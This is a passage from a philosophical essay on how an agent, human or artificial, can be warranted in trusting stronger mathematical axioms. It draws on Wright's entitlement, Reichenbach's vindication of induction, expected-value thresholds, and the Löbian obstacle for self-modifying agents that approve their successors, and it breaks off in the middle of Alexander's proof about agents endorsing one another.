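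People had thought carefully about whether to believe ETH. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of such assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. About two years before the refutation, Gasarch drafted a note on why people believed ETH and two similar conjectures, one about finding three numbers in a list that add up to 0 and the other about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The main reason in each case was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. Gasarch published the note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after AI systems had refuted all three. A fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, had turned out to be true, so Gasarch scored himself "1-for-4".

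The evidence in the Bayesian example was of this kind. Decades of failure showed that people could not easily find a better algorithm, but not that none existed. Then the search suddenly improved. The improvement also makes future failures more informative. If systems this capable search hard for a contradiction in ZFC and find none, that will be stronger evidence of consistency than the same number of years of failed searching was before.

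The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, turned out to be true. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the primes are spread out about as evenly as one could hope. Number theorists had already proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ..." when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the community behind the proof checker Lean as having "full confidence" in the proof, and The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) also reports its confirmation. The earlier evidence had been more varied than the evidence for ETH. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros, André Weil had proved an analogue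 in the 1940s, and results such as Vinogradov's had confirmed some of the hypothesis's consequences. Varied evidence seems to me more reliable in principle than a record of failed attempts, but a handful of famous cases can't establish this.

Conjectures like these differ from axioms in how people use them and how they can fail. Complexity theorists proved statements of the form "if ETH, then φ" rather than adding ETH to their theory, and those statements are still theorems. The refutation only removed a reason to believe φ, which may still be true, as Computational Complexity points out. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made every theorem that assumed it unconditional. An agent can treat a doubtful axiom the same way by recording which conclusions depend on it, but it still has to decide whether to rely on the axiom when it acts.

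The existing axioms were also strong enough to settle ETH and the Riemann hypothesis. But if ZFC + PD is consistent, ZFC neither proves nor refutes PD, so no proof from the accepted axioms can show whether the set theorists who believe PD are right. Mathematicians' record on conjectures gives some idea of how good their judgement is on questions whose answers they can eventually check. They have no such record for axioms, except where someone found a contradiction.

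### Why success supports consistency more than truth

Suppose a new axiom A implies φ, and somebody later proves φ in T alone. If T had proved ¬φ instead, T + A would have been inconsistent. Tests of this kind can therefore expose an axiom that contradicts T, but every axiom consistent with T passes them, even if it is false. If T does not settle A, both A and ¬A pass.

Testing an axiom by its consequences in arithmetic cannot settle the continuum hypothesis (CH). Gödel's work and Paul Cohen's method of forcing imply that ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH prove exactly the same statements of arithmetic as ZFC, so no calculation with whole numbers could favour one over the other.

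Large cardinal axioms have new arithmetical consequences. Some state that no number has a certain checkable property, and a record without contradictions supports these because they are true if the theory is consistent. Such a record is not enough for consequences stating that some number has the property, because the unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA) would have an equally clean record. An agent can gain some confidence in a theory's claims that programs will finish by running them and seeing many finish. But it can never observe that a program will run forever, so evidence against such a theory has to come from elsewhere.

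### Whether fruitfulness is evidence at all

Critics object that an axiom can be useful without being true. Gödel answered by comparing sets with the unobserved objects of physics, which scientists accept because theories about them succeed. But unlike electrons, which help cause the observations that support them, sets do not cause anyone to prove a theorem. Wrigley (2019), in *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory*, argues that the comparison fails to support large cardinals even if, as Gödel believed, sets exist independently of us.

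In *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?*, Maddy (2000) defends large cardinals in another way, appealing partly to a goal of set theory, which is to provide one framework in which all of mathematics can be interpreted. An axiom that enlarges the framework serves that goal. Maddy agrees with the logician Harvey Friedman that mathematicians in other fields do not yet have goals that require large cardinals. Set theory's goal of a single framework is a good reason for set theorists to use the axioms, but it is closer to a pragmatic justification than to evidence of truth, and it does not help an agent determine whether a program will finish.

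Barton and colleagues question whether intrinsic and extrinsic justification can be separated. They argue that the boundary is unclear, and that it is often hard to tell whether an axiom has either kind of support. They see justifying an axiom as a single process of finding which principles explain the mathematics we have. PD supports their doubts. Set theorists judged it by its consequences, but many of those consequences counted in its favour only because they seemed right, a kind of judgement people usually call intrinsic.

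Heron replies that nobody has yet explained what it means for an axiom to explain mathematical facts, so "the best explanation" does not identify a particular axiom. He prefers to speak of theoretical virtues, the general merits by which people compare theories, and argues that such comparisons depend partly on who makes them. If so, two careful agents could study the same consequences and reasonably choose different axioms. It is still useful to distinguish accepting an axiom because its consequences agree with independent proofs from accepting it because they seem natural, even if the boundary is vague, because different things would change the agent's mind. In the first case, the agent should give up the axiom if an independent proof contradicts one of its consequences, while in the second the agent can consult only their own sense of what is natural.

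### Pluralism

A pluralist can accept much of this and conclude that there is often no single correct axiom, and that incompatible theories may be equally legitimate. Cheng distinguishes two versions of this view. In the first, the theories are equally well justified within a shared language. In the second, which Lavinia Picollo and Daniel Waxman defend, each theory may be true in its own language, so one person could assert an axiom and another deny it, and both could be right.

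Koellner treats pluralism as a matter of degree. He rejects it for arithmetic, and thinks the evidence for determinacy counts against it for statements about sets of whole numbers. But he leaves it open for CH, where the evidence may not decide the question. This view fits the evidence well, since large cardinals settle PD but, as far as anyone knows, no standard large-cardinal axiom settles CH.

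Steel argues against treating PD and V = L as equals, and Maddy endorses the argument. Someone who accepts PD can read every theorem of a V = L believer as a theorem about L, the part of the universe that V = L admits, and the believer would agree that this translation keeps the meaning. No such translation exists in the other direction. Steel concludes that V = L does not really settle new questions, because it only replaces questions about all sets with questions about L that ZFC had already answered. The argument gives a good reason to work with PD, since PD leaves more mathematics available, but a pluralist can still reply that this does not show that PD is true.

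Pluralism is much less attractive for arithmetic. Cheng considers a radical version on which every consistent theory of arithmetic is legitimate, and finds it coherent but of no help in choosing between theories. He argues for PA + Con(PA) over PA + ¬Con(PA) on several grounds. PA + Con(PA) is stronger than PA in that PA cannot interpret it, whereas PA can interpret PA + ¬Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) also fits into the series of theories that mathematicians actually use, all of which have so far lined up in order of strength. This ordering is an observation about known theories, not a theorem, and it depends on which theories count as natural.

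Cheng thinks the case is stronger for some arithmetical statements than for others. Friedman has found concrete statements about finite objects whose proofs require large cardinals, so we can be no more justified in accepting these statements than in accepting those cardinals. Cheng therefore proposes that the reasons for choosing between a statement and its negation vary with the strength of the set theory needed to prove the statement. But an agent can't treat both answers as acceptable just because the reasons for each are weak. If one theory implies that a program will stop and another implies that it will run forever, an agent waiting for the output needs to know which is right, even if it has no good way to find out.

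## Warrant without evidence: entitlement and pragmatic justification

An agent with no good way to find out whether an axiom is true may still have to decide whether to rely on it. People are often in this position with their own faculties. Anyone who reads a clock relies on their eyesight, usually without having tested it, and reading an eye chart to test it would mean relying on the same eyes. Some philosophers argue that people can have warrant for this kind of reliance without evidence. Tyler Burge and Crispin Wright both call this warrant an entitlement, but they give different accounts of it. Hans Reichenbach instead offered a pragmatic justification, based on what people need to do.

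### Burge: relying on a source

Burge divides warrant into justification and entitlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains that justification, in his sense, is warrant by reasons that a person can reach by reflection. A detective who infers a suspect's guilt from fingerprints and a motive has a justification. Someone who sees an apple and believes it is there draws no inference, and a small child with the same belief could not defend it, but Burge holds that both have warrant. In his view, people are entitled to rely on perception, memory, reasoning and the word of others unless they have grounds for doubt. This entitlement requires the source to be reliable in normal conditions but does not require anyone to know that it is.

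Reliability alone does not seem to be enough for warrant. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects who has no evidence that he has this power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but most people feel that he has no warrant for this belief. Horsten replies that there are strong initial grounds for doubting such a power, since other people do not seem to have it, and that nobody may rely on it until thorough tests have removed the doubt.

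An agent offered a stronger theory T′ is in much the same position. T′ may be sound, but the agent has never relied on it and knows that plausible theories have turned out to be inconsistent. Burge's entitlement fits the reasoning an agent already uses much better than it fits a theory the agent is still considering.

### Wright: what an inquiry takes for granted

Wright's entitlements are to particular propositions, such as "my eyes are working properly now". They belong to what he calls a cognitive project, which Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, defines as a question together with a procedure for answering it. He had set out the conditions for entitlement ten years earlier, in his half of Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004). A proposition P is a presupposition of a project if doubting P in advance would rationally commit you to doubting the significance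 or competence of the project. You are entitled to a presupposition P if two further conditions hold:

- You have no sufficient reason to believe that P is untrue.
- The attempt to justify P would involve further presuppositions "of no more secure a prior standing", and so on without limit.

The second condition is that anyone who accepted a duty to justify P would take on an endless series of projects, each meant to support the one before. Wright adds that the original project must matter enough, meaning that we either need to carry it out or "cannot lose and may gain by doing so".

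When you count the books on a shelf, you presuppose that your eyes and memory are working and that no books appear or vanish while you count. You could investigate any of this, but you would use your eyes and memory again. Wright concludes that responsible inquiry can't require us to check every presupposition first, because no inquiry could meet that standard.

The conditions are meant to exclude silly entitlements. Someone who predicts horse races by rolling dice presupposes that the dice are a good guide. This presupposition fails the second condition, because we could easily discredit the method by watching the races, which relies on nothing as doubtful as the dice. Wright also denies that this kind of entitlement settles what exists. We may be entitled to trust our sense of what is possible, but that would not entitle us to David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as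 ours.

This restriction matters for set theory. Someone who works in ZFC presupposes that ZFC is consistent, and might be entitled to that. But work in ZFC does not presuppose that there are measurable cardinals, which is also a claim about what exists. So Wright's entitlement might support the step from a theory to its consistency, but it gives little support to a new large cardinal axiom.

### From PA to its consistency

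Horsten works out that first step in detail. He imagines a mathematician who fully believes the axioms of PA and has a justification for them that does not extend to PA's consistency, a question she has never considered. Her project is to answer questions about whole numbers by proofs in PA. She has no reason to think PA inconsistent, and an attempt to justify its consistency would use assumptions no more secure than PA. By Wright's conditions, she is entitled to rely on its consistency. To reach a belief that PA is consistent, she has to go through three stages of reflection:

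1. She examines what she is disposed to believe. She notices that she accepts an induction axiom because of its form, whatever property it concerns. By induction on the length of proofs, she concludes that she is disposed to believe everything PA proves.
2. She realises that if she derived a contradiction in PA, her commitment to it would collapse. She can now weaken that commitment or come to believe that PA is consistent. It would be irrational to go on fully believing the axioms while treating a contradiction as a real possibility. So if she keeps her full commitment, she forms the belief.
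3. She works out how to express "provable in PA" as a property of numbers, and proves that this translation is correct. Her belief then becomes a belief in the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

Stages 1 and 3 use induction for properties outside the language of arithmetic, but Horsten notes that the theories they require prove no arithmetical sentence that PA does not. The argument therefore does not assume its conclusion. The extra strength comes from stage 2, where the mathematician keeps her commitment and forms a new belief without an argument for it. Her warrant drops from justification to entitlement at this stage, according to Horsten, but he thinks she has earned the belief through cognitive work that carries some risk. If she knew the axioms of PA to begin with, she now knows that PA is consistent.

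The coherence requirement in the second stage is convincing. The axioms of PA cannot all be true unless PA is consistent, so nobody should be more confident of all the axioms together than of PA's consistency. But Horsten accepts that the mathematician can meet this requirement equally well by becoming less confident of the axioms. He knows mathematicians who, on realising that they rely on the consistency of ZFC, accept ZFC more cautiously, though their daily work looks the same. He follows Bas van Fraassen in holding that it is rational to believe anything one is not rationally compelled to disbelieve. Reflection therefore permits the new belief but does not require it, and Horsten rejects the version of the implicit commitment thesis on which the belief is required.

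An artificial agent might find the first stage easier than a person does, because it can read its own list of axioms, but the other limits would still apply. Horsten does not claim that a similar process leads to uniform reflection, so the agent would gain no general assurance about theorems of the form "this program will finish."

It is also unclear whether an agent could repeat the process, because Horsten requires that the starting theory be justified. Someone who believes whatever a guru teaches, only because they assume he is holy, does not become entitled to think him reliable by noticing that they rely on him. After one round of reflection, the mathematician's theory is PA + Con(PA), and she is entitled to Con(PA) but has no justification for it. To reflect again, she would need a further argument that an entitlement is a good enough starting point.

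### Reichenbach's vindication of induction

Pragmatic justification starts from an aim. Reichenbach used it to answer David Hume, who had asked what entitles us to expect that patterns we have observed will continue. Any argument from past success seems to assume what it is meant to prove. Reichenbach argued that if any method of prediction can succeed, induction can, but he did not try to show that induction will succeed.

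Suppose you want to know how often a certain kind of event happens in the long run. Let fₙ be the proportion of the first n cases in which it happened, and always use fₙ as your estimate. If these proportions approach some value p, then whatever margin of error you choose, your estimates will eventually stay within it, because that is what it means to approach p. If the proportions never approach any value, there is no long-run proportion to find.

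Wright compares the choice to that of Robinson Crusoe, starving on an island where the only food is unfamiliar fruit:

| | The fruit is nutritious | The fruit is not nutritious |
|---|---|---|
| Eat it | Survive | Die |
| Don't eat it | Die | Die |

Crusoe should eat the fruit even if he has no evidence about it, because eating is better in one case and no worse in the other. Decision theorists say that eating *dominates* not eating. Reichenbach thought induction dominates other methods in the same way, since it succeeds if nature is regular and loses nothing if it isn't.

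Reichenbach's argument has two well-known weaknesses. Wright points out that some odd method might happen to do better than induction in a chaotic world. The argument also supports too many methods. For example, it equally vindicates a rule that estimates one half for the first million cases and fₙ after that, because that rule's estimates also approach p. An agent that needs new axioms would have a similar problem, since it might show that it cannot reach its goals without some stronger theory, but this would not help it choose between projective determinacy and V = L.

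### Methods that a thinker cannot do without

Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, develop Reichenbach's idea into a general account. A *basic* method is one that supports a thinker's other methods and that no other method supports. Their example is inference to the best explanation, which means believing whatever would best explain the facts one has. They hold that a thinker is justified in using a method as basic, unless something defeats the justification, if there is a project that is rationally required for the thinker and meets two conditions:

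- It is possible for the thinker to succeed in the project by using the method.
- It is impossible for the thinker to succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

A method is ineffective if the thinker could not succeed by using it. The second condition therefore allows other methods to work too, provided that this one works whenever any of them does. Required projects include understanding the world, deciding what to do and planning for the future. A creature that never tried to understand anything around it would fail as a rational being. People could not succeed in understanding the world if inference to the best explanation did not work, so they are justified in using it.

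The word "required" is essential to the account. If a method is necessary for an optional project, we can either use the method or give up the project. Enoch and Schechter say that the right choice then depends on how likely the method is to succeed and how valuable the project is. We can ignore the odds of success only when we are not permitted to give up the project.

Enoch and Schechter's account might justify an agent in using its basic logic, and perhaps elementary arithmetic, but it does not easily extend to T′. An agent considering whether to adopt T′ evaluates it using reasoning the agent already relies on, so T′ is not basic for that agent. Enoch and Schechter say it is irresponsible to use a non-basic method without a justification for it. Most projects that an agent is rationally required to pursue also do not depend on T′. A designer could build T′ into the agent from the start,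 but would then need a justification for choosing it.

### When there is something to lose

Suppose that adopting T′ gains the agent 10 if T′ is sound and loses it 100 if not, while staying with T gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that T′ is sound, the expected value of adopting it is

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

This is positive only if p exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91. At p = 0.9, adopting T′ loses 1 on average, and at p = 0.5 it loses 45.

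Staying with T might also be costly, for example if the agent faces a danger that it can't avoid with T alone. The table shows how this changes the decision:

| Value of staying with T | Adopt T′ if p is greater than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 |
| −50 | 0.455 |
| −90 | 0.091 |
| −100 | 0 |

The last row describes Crusoe's situation, where staying put is as bad as the worst outcome of adoption, so any chance of success justifies adoption. Reichenbach can defend induction without evidence about nature because he thinks induction puts nothing at risk. Wright's phrase "cannot lose and may gain" describes the same situation. In the first row, the agent can lose a great deal, so it needs evidence, and the fact that it would benefit from T′ is not evidence.

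In the earlier example of quiet decades, the agent's starting probability of 0.9 was just below this threshold. Whether it rose above the threshold depended on how likely the agent thought people were to find a flaw. Even above the threshold, it might not be high enough, because it was the probability that the theory was consistent, and a theory is less likely to be sound than consistent.

The agent can also reduce what it stands to lose by using T′ only to look for promising ideas, then proving the results in T before acting on them. If a false lead wastes 1 unit of effort and a good one still gains 10, using T′ is worthwhile whenever p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. This works only for results that T can prove.

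### Does doubt spread upwards?

If an agent relies on T′ by entitlement alone, everything it proves in T′ might seem no better than an assumption. Wright calls this the *leaching* problem and credits a sharper version to Sebastiano Moruzzi. Let C be a presupposition and P an ordinary belief that depends on it. We run a risk in accepting C, since we have no evidence for it, so we seem to run a risk in accepting P too. It is then hard to see how we could know P, because knowledge is supposed to be safe.

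Wright replied in 2004 that the risk lies in the further belief that our evidence for P is good, and does not pass to P itself. If P is that it is snowing, our eyes may in fact be giving us excellent evidence for it. So we may know that it is snowing, and be entitled to claim that we know, without knowing that we know.

The reply may be right about knowledge, but it does not help an agent decide how much to stake on a theorem. Suppose the agent gives T′ a probability of 0.9 of being sound, and thinks a theorem like φ has an even chance of being true if T′ is unsound. If the agent's only evidence for φ is a proof in T′, it should give φ a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The agent's doubt about φ is then half its doubt about T′. Doubt about T′ has more effect on a plan that requires many theorems to be true at once, because at least one of them is more likely to be false if T′ is unsound.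 The agent's confidence that they are all true may fall close to 0.9.

Horsten describes a different leaching problem, about the kind of warrant mathematicians have. If the only support for the axiom of choice were a philosophical argument about sets forming in stages, every theorem that uses the axiom would depend partly on philosophy. That seems wrong, because mathematicians can use the axiom without knowing the argument. Horsten suggests that they respond directly to qualities such as simplicity and fruitfulness, much as people respond to what they see, and that this gives them warrant without reasons. If so, their warrant depends on how reliable these responses are. A proof checker has no such responses, and an agent that had learned to imitate them would still have to show that they lead to true axioms.

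### Whether Frege was entitled to his system

Gottlob Frege's Basic Law V, which gives every property a class, is a hard test case. Before Russell found the contradiction, Frege had no sufficient reason to think his system was inconsistent. As far as he could tell, any attempt to prove it consistent would have relied on principles no safer than his own axioms. His project was also valuable. So he seems to have met Wright's conditions and been entitled to rely on the consistency of an inconsistent system.

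A defender of entitlement can accept this, because entitlements are not guarantees, and Frege lost his as soon as he learned of the contradiction. Horsten's requirement that the starting theory be justified does not clearly exclude Frege, since he had much better reasons for his axioms than the guru's follower has. But if an entitlement can support an inconsistent theory for years, an agent should not treat an entitlement as evidence that its theory is safe.

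The defender might instead deny that Frege met the second condition. Wright excludes the dice method because we can discredit it by more secure means. Russell discredited Frege's system with a few lines of elementary logic, which is more secure than Basic Law V. On this view, Frege never had an entitlement, even though he could not have known that. But any inconsistent theory has a finite derivation of a contradiction, which people can check in the same way. No inconsistent theory would then meet the condition, and whether an agent was entitled to its theory would depend on whether such a derivation exists, which is what the agent wanted to know. This also conflicts with Wright's aim that people can recognise their entitlements by reflection.

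On Enoch and Schechter's account, an inconsistent system also fails the first condition, however careful its user has been, because it cannot serve its purpose. They concede that someone whom an evil demon deceives about everything may lack a justification that we have, even though that person has the same experiences as we do and neither of us is to blame. They think every plausible theory has to accept something of this kind. In *Internalism and Entitlement to Rules and Methods*, Schechter also questions the usual motives for tying entitlement to what is within the thinker's own view. But an agent choosing a theory can't use the rule "adopt T′ if you are entitled to" unless it can tell whether it is entitled, so a warrant it can't recognise gives it no guidance.

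### A method cannot earn trust from its own outputs

An agent can't improve on a bare entitlement to trust T′ by using T′ to check its own theorems. Suppose the agent proves a thousand theorems in T′, uses T′ to judge each one true, and concludes that T′ has an excellent record. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. The record is no evidence that T′ is sound, because every theory passes this test, including the unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA).

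Entitlement seems to invite this mistake, because it allows us to use a method before we have evidence that it is reliable. Wright's example is a visitor to a zoo who sees what look like zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules in disguise. The visitor was already taking it for granted that they are not disguised mules, and now seems to have visual evidence for it. In 2004 Wright denied that evidence that the animals are zebras carries over to the claim that they are not disguised mules. By 2014 an argument from Aidan McGlynn had persuaded him that it does, but he added that this evidence can never make that claim more credible than it was before.

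A calculation supports Wright's limit. Suppose that before looking, the visitor gives a probability of 0.75 to zebras, 0.05 to disguised mules and 0.2 to animals that look nothing like zebras. Seeing stripes rules out the last possibility and raises the probability of zebras to 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94. But it lowers the probability that the animals are not disguised mules from 0.95 to about 0.94, because disguised mules would look just like zebras.

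Enoch and Schechter are more willing to let a method support itself. They consider an argument that inference to the best explanation must be reliable, because science uses it and science's success would otherwise be a mystery. This argument is itself an inference to the best explanation. Such an argument is usually useless, because we may use a method only if we already have reason to think it reliable. Enoch and Schechter hold that basic methods do not need this prior support, so such an argument may have some value in their case.

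Even if they are right, the argument from science's success has force only because science might have failed. The agent's score for T′ could not have been different. Comparing its answers with calculations, or with proofs in T, could expose a mistake. So the agent can collect evidence about T′ while using it, provided that it checks the answers by some means other than T′.

### Belief or permission to act

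You can have a good reason to act on an assumption without having a reason to believe it. Wright gives an example from Stephen Schiffer, in which an insurance company offers you a free policy at the airport. You lose nothing by taking it, and your heirs gain if the plane crashes, so you should take it. But taking the policy doesn't mean you accept that the plane will crash, since you would not board if you believed that.

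Wright therefore had to explain how a pragmatic argument could support anything like belief. Suppose you have only one tape measure and no idea whether it is accurate. You may use its readings as a working assumption, but you can't rationally believe them while keeping an open mind about the tape. In the same way, an agent that merely acts as if T′ were sound has no right to be confident of what T′ proves. Wright concluded that an entitlement must be an entitlement to *trust*, which excludes doubt but needs little or no evidence. In 2014 he proposed that the pragmatic argument should compare the results of trusting induction with those of not trusting it. He grants that people can't simply choose to trust, but we can still judge the trust they already have by the standards that would apply if they could choose it.

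Duncan Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins object that this gives only a practical reason to trust, which does not answer a sceptic who asks for a reason to think our beliefs true. Wright replies that practical reasons take their character from the aims they serve, so if trusting something helps us gain true beliefs, the reason for trusting it is epistemic. He also acknowledges an uncomfortable case, in which a demon will teach you powerful new mathematical methods if you first bring yourself to believe Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. You would believe the conjecture to gain knowledge, yet Wright agrees that something would still seem wrong with the belief.

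Horsten's mathematician avoids this problem because she does not adopt her belief to gain a benefit. She finds that she already depends on PA's consistency, and her new belief makes her view coherent. That defence covers a theory she already believes, but not one she would merely like to use. Enoch and Schechter answer that they are explaining why certain methods are justified, and do not expect anyone to adopt a method because it is useful. An agent that chose T′ for its benefits would be adopting it for that reason.

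The demon's offer is realistic for a machine. A person can't decide to believe Goldbach's conjecture, but a designer can set an agent's probability for "T′ is sound" to any number. Suppose the evidence supports 0.8, but the designer enters 0.99 because the agent's project can't go ahead otherwise. With the earlier stakes, the agent will calculate an expected gain of 8.9 from adopting T′, while the evidence implies an expected loss of 12. The designer would do better to leave the probability at 0.8 and let the agent use T′ as a working assumption in tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

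## An agent that trusts only what it can prove

A designer who does not want to choose a probability for "T′ is sound" could build an agent that acts only on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such an agent in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted its method of making decisions to *tile*, meaning that the agent would have no motive to remove it from later versions or successors. But an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving even an exact copy of itself.

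### The step that needs reflection

The agent reasons in a theory T and has a goal G, which it either achieves or does not. It performs an act only if T proves that the act will achieve G. One possible act is to build a successor that follows the same rule but looks for its proofs in a theory S.

The parent usually can't predict what the successor will do, since it would have little need for a successor whose every move it could work out in advance. It therefore has to argue from the successor's rule:

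1. If I build the successor, it will perform some act b.
2. It performs b only if S proves "if the successor does b, then G".
3. So S proves "if the successor does b, then G".
4. So if the successor does b, then G.
5. The successor does b, so G.

Line 4 moves from "S proves this" to "this is true". The parent needs that step for every act the successor might choose, so T has to contain a reflection principle for S, at least for statements of this form.

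Suppose S is T itself. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. Here φ is "if the successor does b, then G", so the parent can take the step to line 4 only for acts that T can prove successful without that step. A stronger S doesn't help, because a reflection principle for S also covers everything T proves.

The argument works if T contains a reflection principle for S, but then T proves that S is consistent, so S cannot include all of T. Let T₀ be PA, and let each T_{n+1} be T_n plus uniform reflection for T_n. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor in T₂, which can approve one in T₁, which can approve one in T₀. The agent in T₀ cannot approve any successor that reasons in PA, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

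Having to give each successor a weaker theory is less limiting than it sounds. The successor may still be faster, search for proofs more cleverly and know more about the world. If T₀ were ZFC instead of PA, every generation would keep all of ZFC. The line of successors could also be very long. A designer can start an agent in T_{1,000,000} almost as easily as in T₃, because a short program can list the axioms of either.

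I think the main problem is that the agent rejects a successor exactly like itself without finding any fault in it. A rule that makes an agent reject its own copies seems a poor account of good reasoning. The agent also cannot adopt a stronger theory under this rule, since it cannot approve even an equally strong one.

### What a solution should provide

A solution should do more than allow an endless line of successors. Nik Weaver, who also challenged the claim that Γ₀ is the limit of predicative mathematics, took up the problem after a MIRI workshop. His *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) describes four kinds of trust that such an agent should have, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each case, the agent may perform some act once it has established a sentence A.

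- *Naturalistic trust.* The agent builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the agent's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The agent should be able to act on the report, but it has to fetch the proof and check every line.
- *Reflective trust.* The agent has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is too long to write out. The agent should be able to act anyway.
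- *Reflectively coherent trust.* The sentence A says that every number has some property. The agent proves that, for each number, it could prove that the number has the property. It should be able to act as if it had proved A.
- *Disjunctive trust.* The agent proves "A, or A is provable". Either way A should hold, but the agent has established neither half.

One can deal with the first two, but not the other two, by letting a proof of "A is provable" permit whatever actions a proof of A permits. Ignoring the words "it is provable that" wherever they occur would permit too much. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", which is Gödel's theorem. Without the references to provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

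Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a theory could have reflectively coherent trust built in, so that whenever it proves that each number provably has some property, it also proves that every number has it. Weaver shows that no consistent theory containing PA can. The argument uses the property "does not code a proof of 0 = 1", which also caused difficulty for Artemov's account of self-verification. Any theory containing PA proves that each number provably has this property, so a theory that also had this kind of trust would prove its own consistency. A solution must therefore change how the agent acts on its theorems or give the agent less than full trust in them.

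### An endless countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two technical repairs. The first replaces the series of theories that ends at T₀ with one that never ends. It relies on a false statement about ZF (ZFC without choice). A simplified version goes as follows.

Let m be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF. Presumably no such number exists, but a theory can include an axiom that one does. For each n, let D_n be PA plus the assumptions that m exists and that whatever T_{m−n} proves is true. So D₀ contains a reflection principle for T_m, D₁ contains one for T_{m−1}, and so on.

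Each theory in this series proves that whatever the next one proves is true. T_m includes a reflection principle for T_{m−1} and can check that m codes a contradiction in ZF, so T_m proves all the axioms of D₁. Since D₀ asserts that whatever T_m proves is true, D₀ also proves that whatever D₁ proves is true. The same reasoning applies to D₁ and D₂, and so on down the series. An agent in D₀ can therefore approve a successor in D₁, which can approve one in D₂, and every generation uses a theory at least as strong as PA.

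According to these theories, the countdown from m will eventually end. If ZF is consistent, then so is every D_n, and the countdown never ends. PA can check that any particular number is not m, so each generation can prove that more will follow. If ZF were inconsistent, m would be an ordinary number and the line of generations would end.

The drawback is that every agent in the line is certain that ZF is inconsistent. Like the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), D₀ is consistent but proves that a certain program will finish when it never will. Such errors can ruin the agent's plans. Suppose the goal is that someone presses a button at some time, and each agent can either press it or build the next agent. D₀ proves that the agent in D₁ will act only in a way that leads to someone pressing the button. The agent in D₀ may therefore build that successor instead of pressing the button itself. The agent in D₁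 may do the same, and so may every later one. In that case nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has a proof that someone will. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

### Safety for κ steps

The second repair, by Benja Fallenstein, avoids false axioms. It adds to PA a constant κ that stands for some unspecified whole number. Call the resulting theory K. For every statement φ(κ), K has the axiom:

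**If κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).**

This is a reflection principle of K for itself, except that the conclusion is about a smaller number. Using a smaller number avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. It also makes the axioms true for every value of κ. They are vacuously true when κ is 0. If they are all true when κ is 5, then everything K proves is true when κ is 5, which is what the axioms require when κ is 6.

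The agent now acts only if K proves that the world will remain safe for the next κ steps. Suppose this agent, the parent, is considering an act that takes one step and then hands control to a successor that follows the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the parent checks directly that the first step is safe. The successor will then act only if K proves that the world will be safe for κ further steps. From this, the parent can conclude by the special axiom that the world will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the first, or κ steps in total. The parent can therefore approve the successor, and the successor can approve its own successor in the same way, with all of them reasoning in K.

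Each of these proofs covers only κ steps. A person looking at the design from outside can conclude that the line is safe for any number of steps, because K is sound for every value of κ. The agent cannot draw that conclusion without a full reflection principle for K. It also can't show that a successor will eventually achieve something. In the button example, κ might be 0, so K does not prove that leaving the button to a successor will complete the task within κ steps. The agent therefore avoids endless delay, but it also can't delegate the task.

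Soares (2014) reports in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove certain convenient facts about their environment, and gives one type of causal graph as an example. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead study agents that maximise expected utility, since Löb's theorem is not the same obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities.

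### No infinite line of knowing parents

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Samuel Alexander proves a parallel result without using self-referential sentences. Alexander considers agents that know only truths and know every logical consequence of what they know. A program could list everything such an agent knows. One agent *totally endorses* another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is truthful. Alexander proves that there is no infinite sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next. For the theorem to hold, the agents need to know only one simple fact about ordinals.

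The proof gives every agent an ordinal. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, explains the idea with programs that print other programs:

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | nothing | 0 |
| P₁ | P₀ | 1 |
| P₂ | P₁ | 2 |
| P_ω | P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on forever | ω |
| P_{ω+1} | P_ω | ω + 1 |

A program counts as a notation if everything it prints is a notation. (The full definition takes the smallest collection of programs with this property.) Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal above those of the programs it prints. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a notation.

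Suppose that X creates Y, and knows Y's code and that Y is truthful.

1. X can write a program P that prints every program that Y would ever list as a notation. It can do this by editing Y's code, without running it.
2. Since X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that everything P prints is a notation.
3. So X knows that P is a notation.
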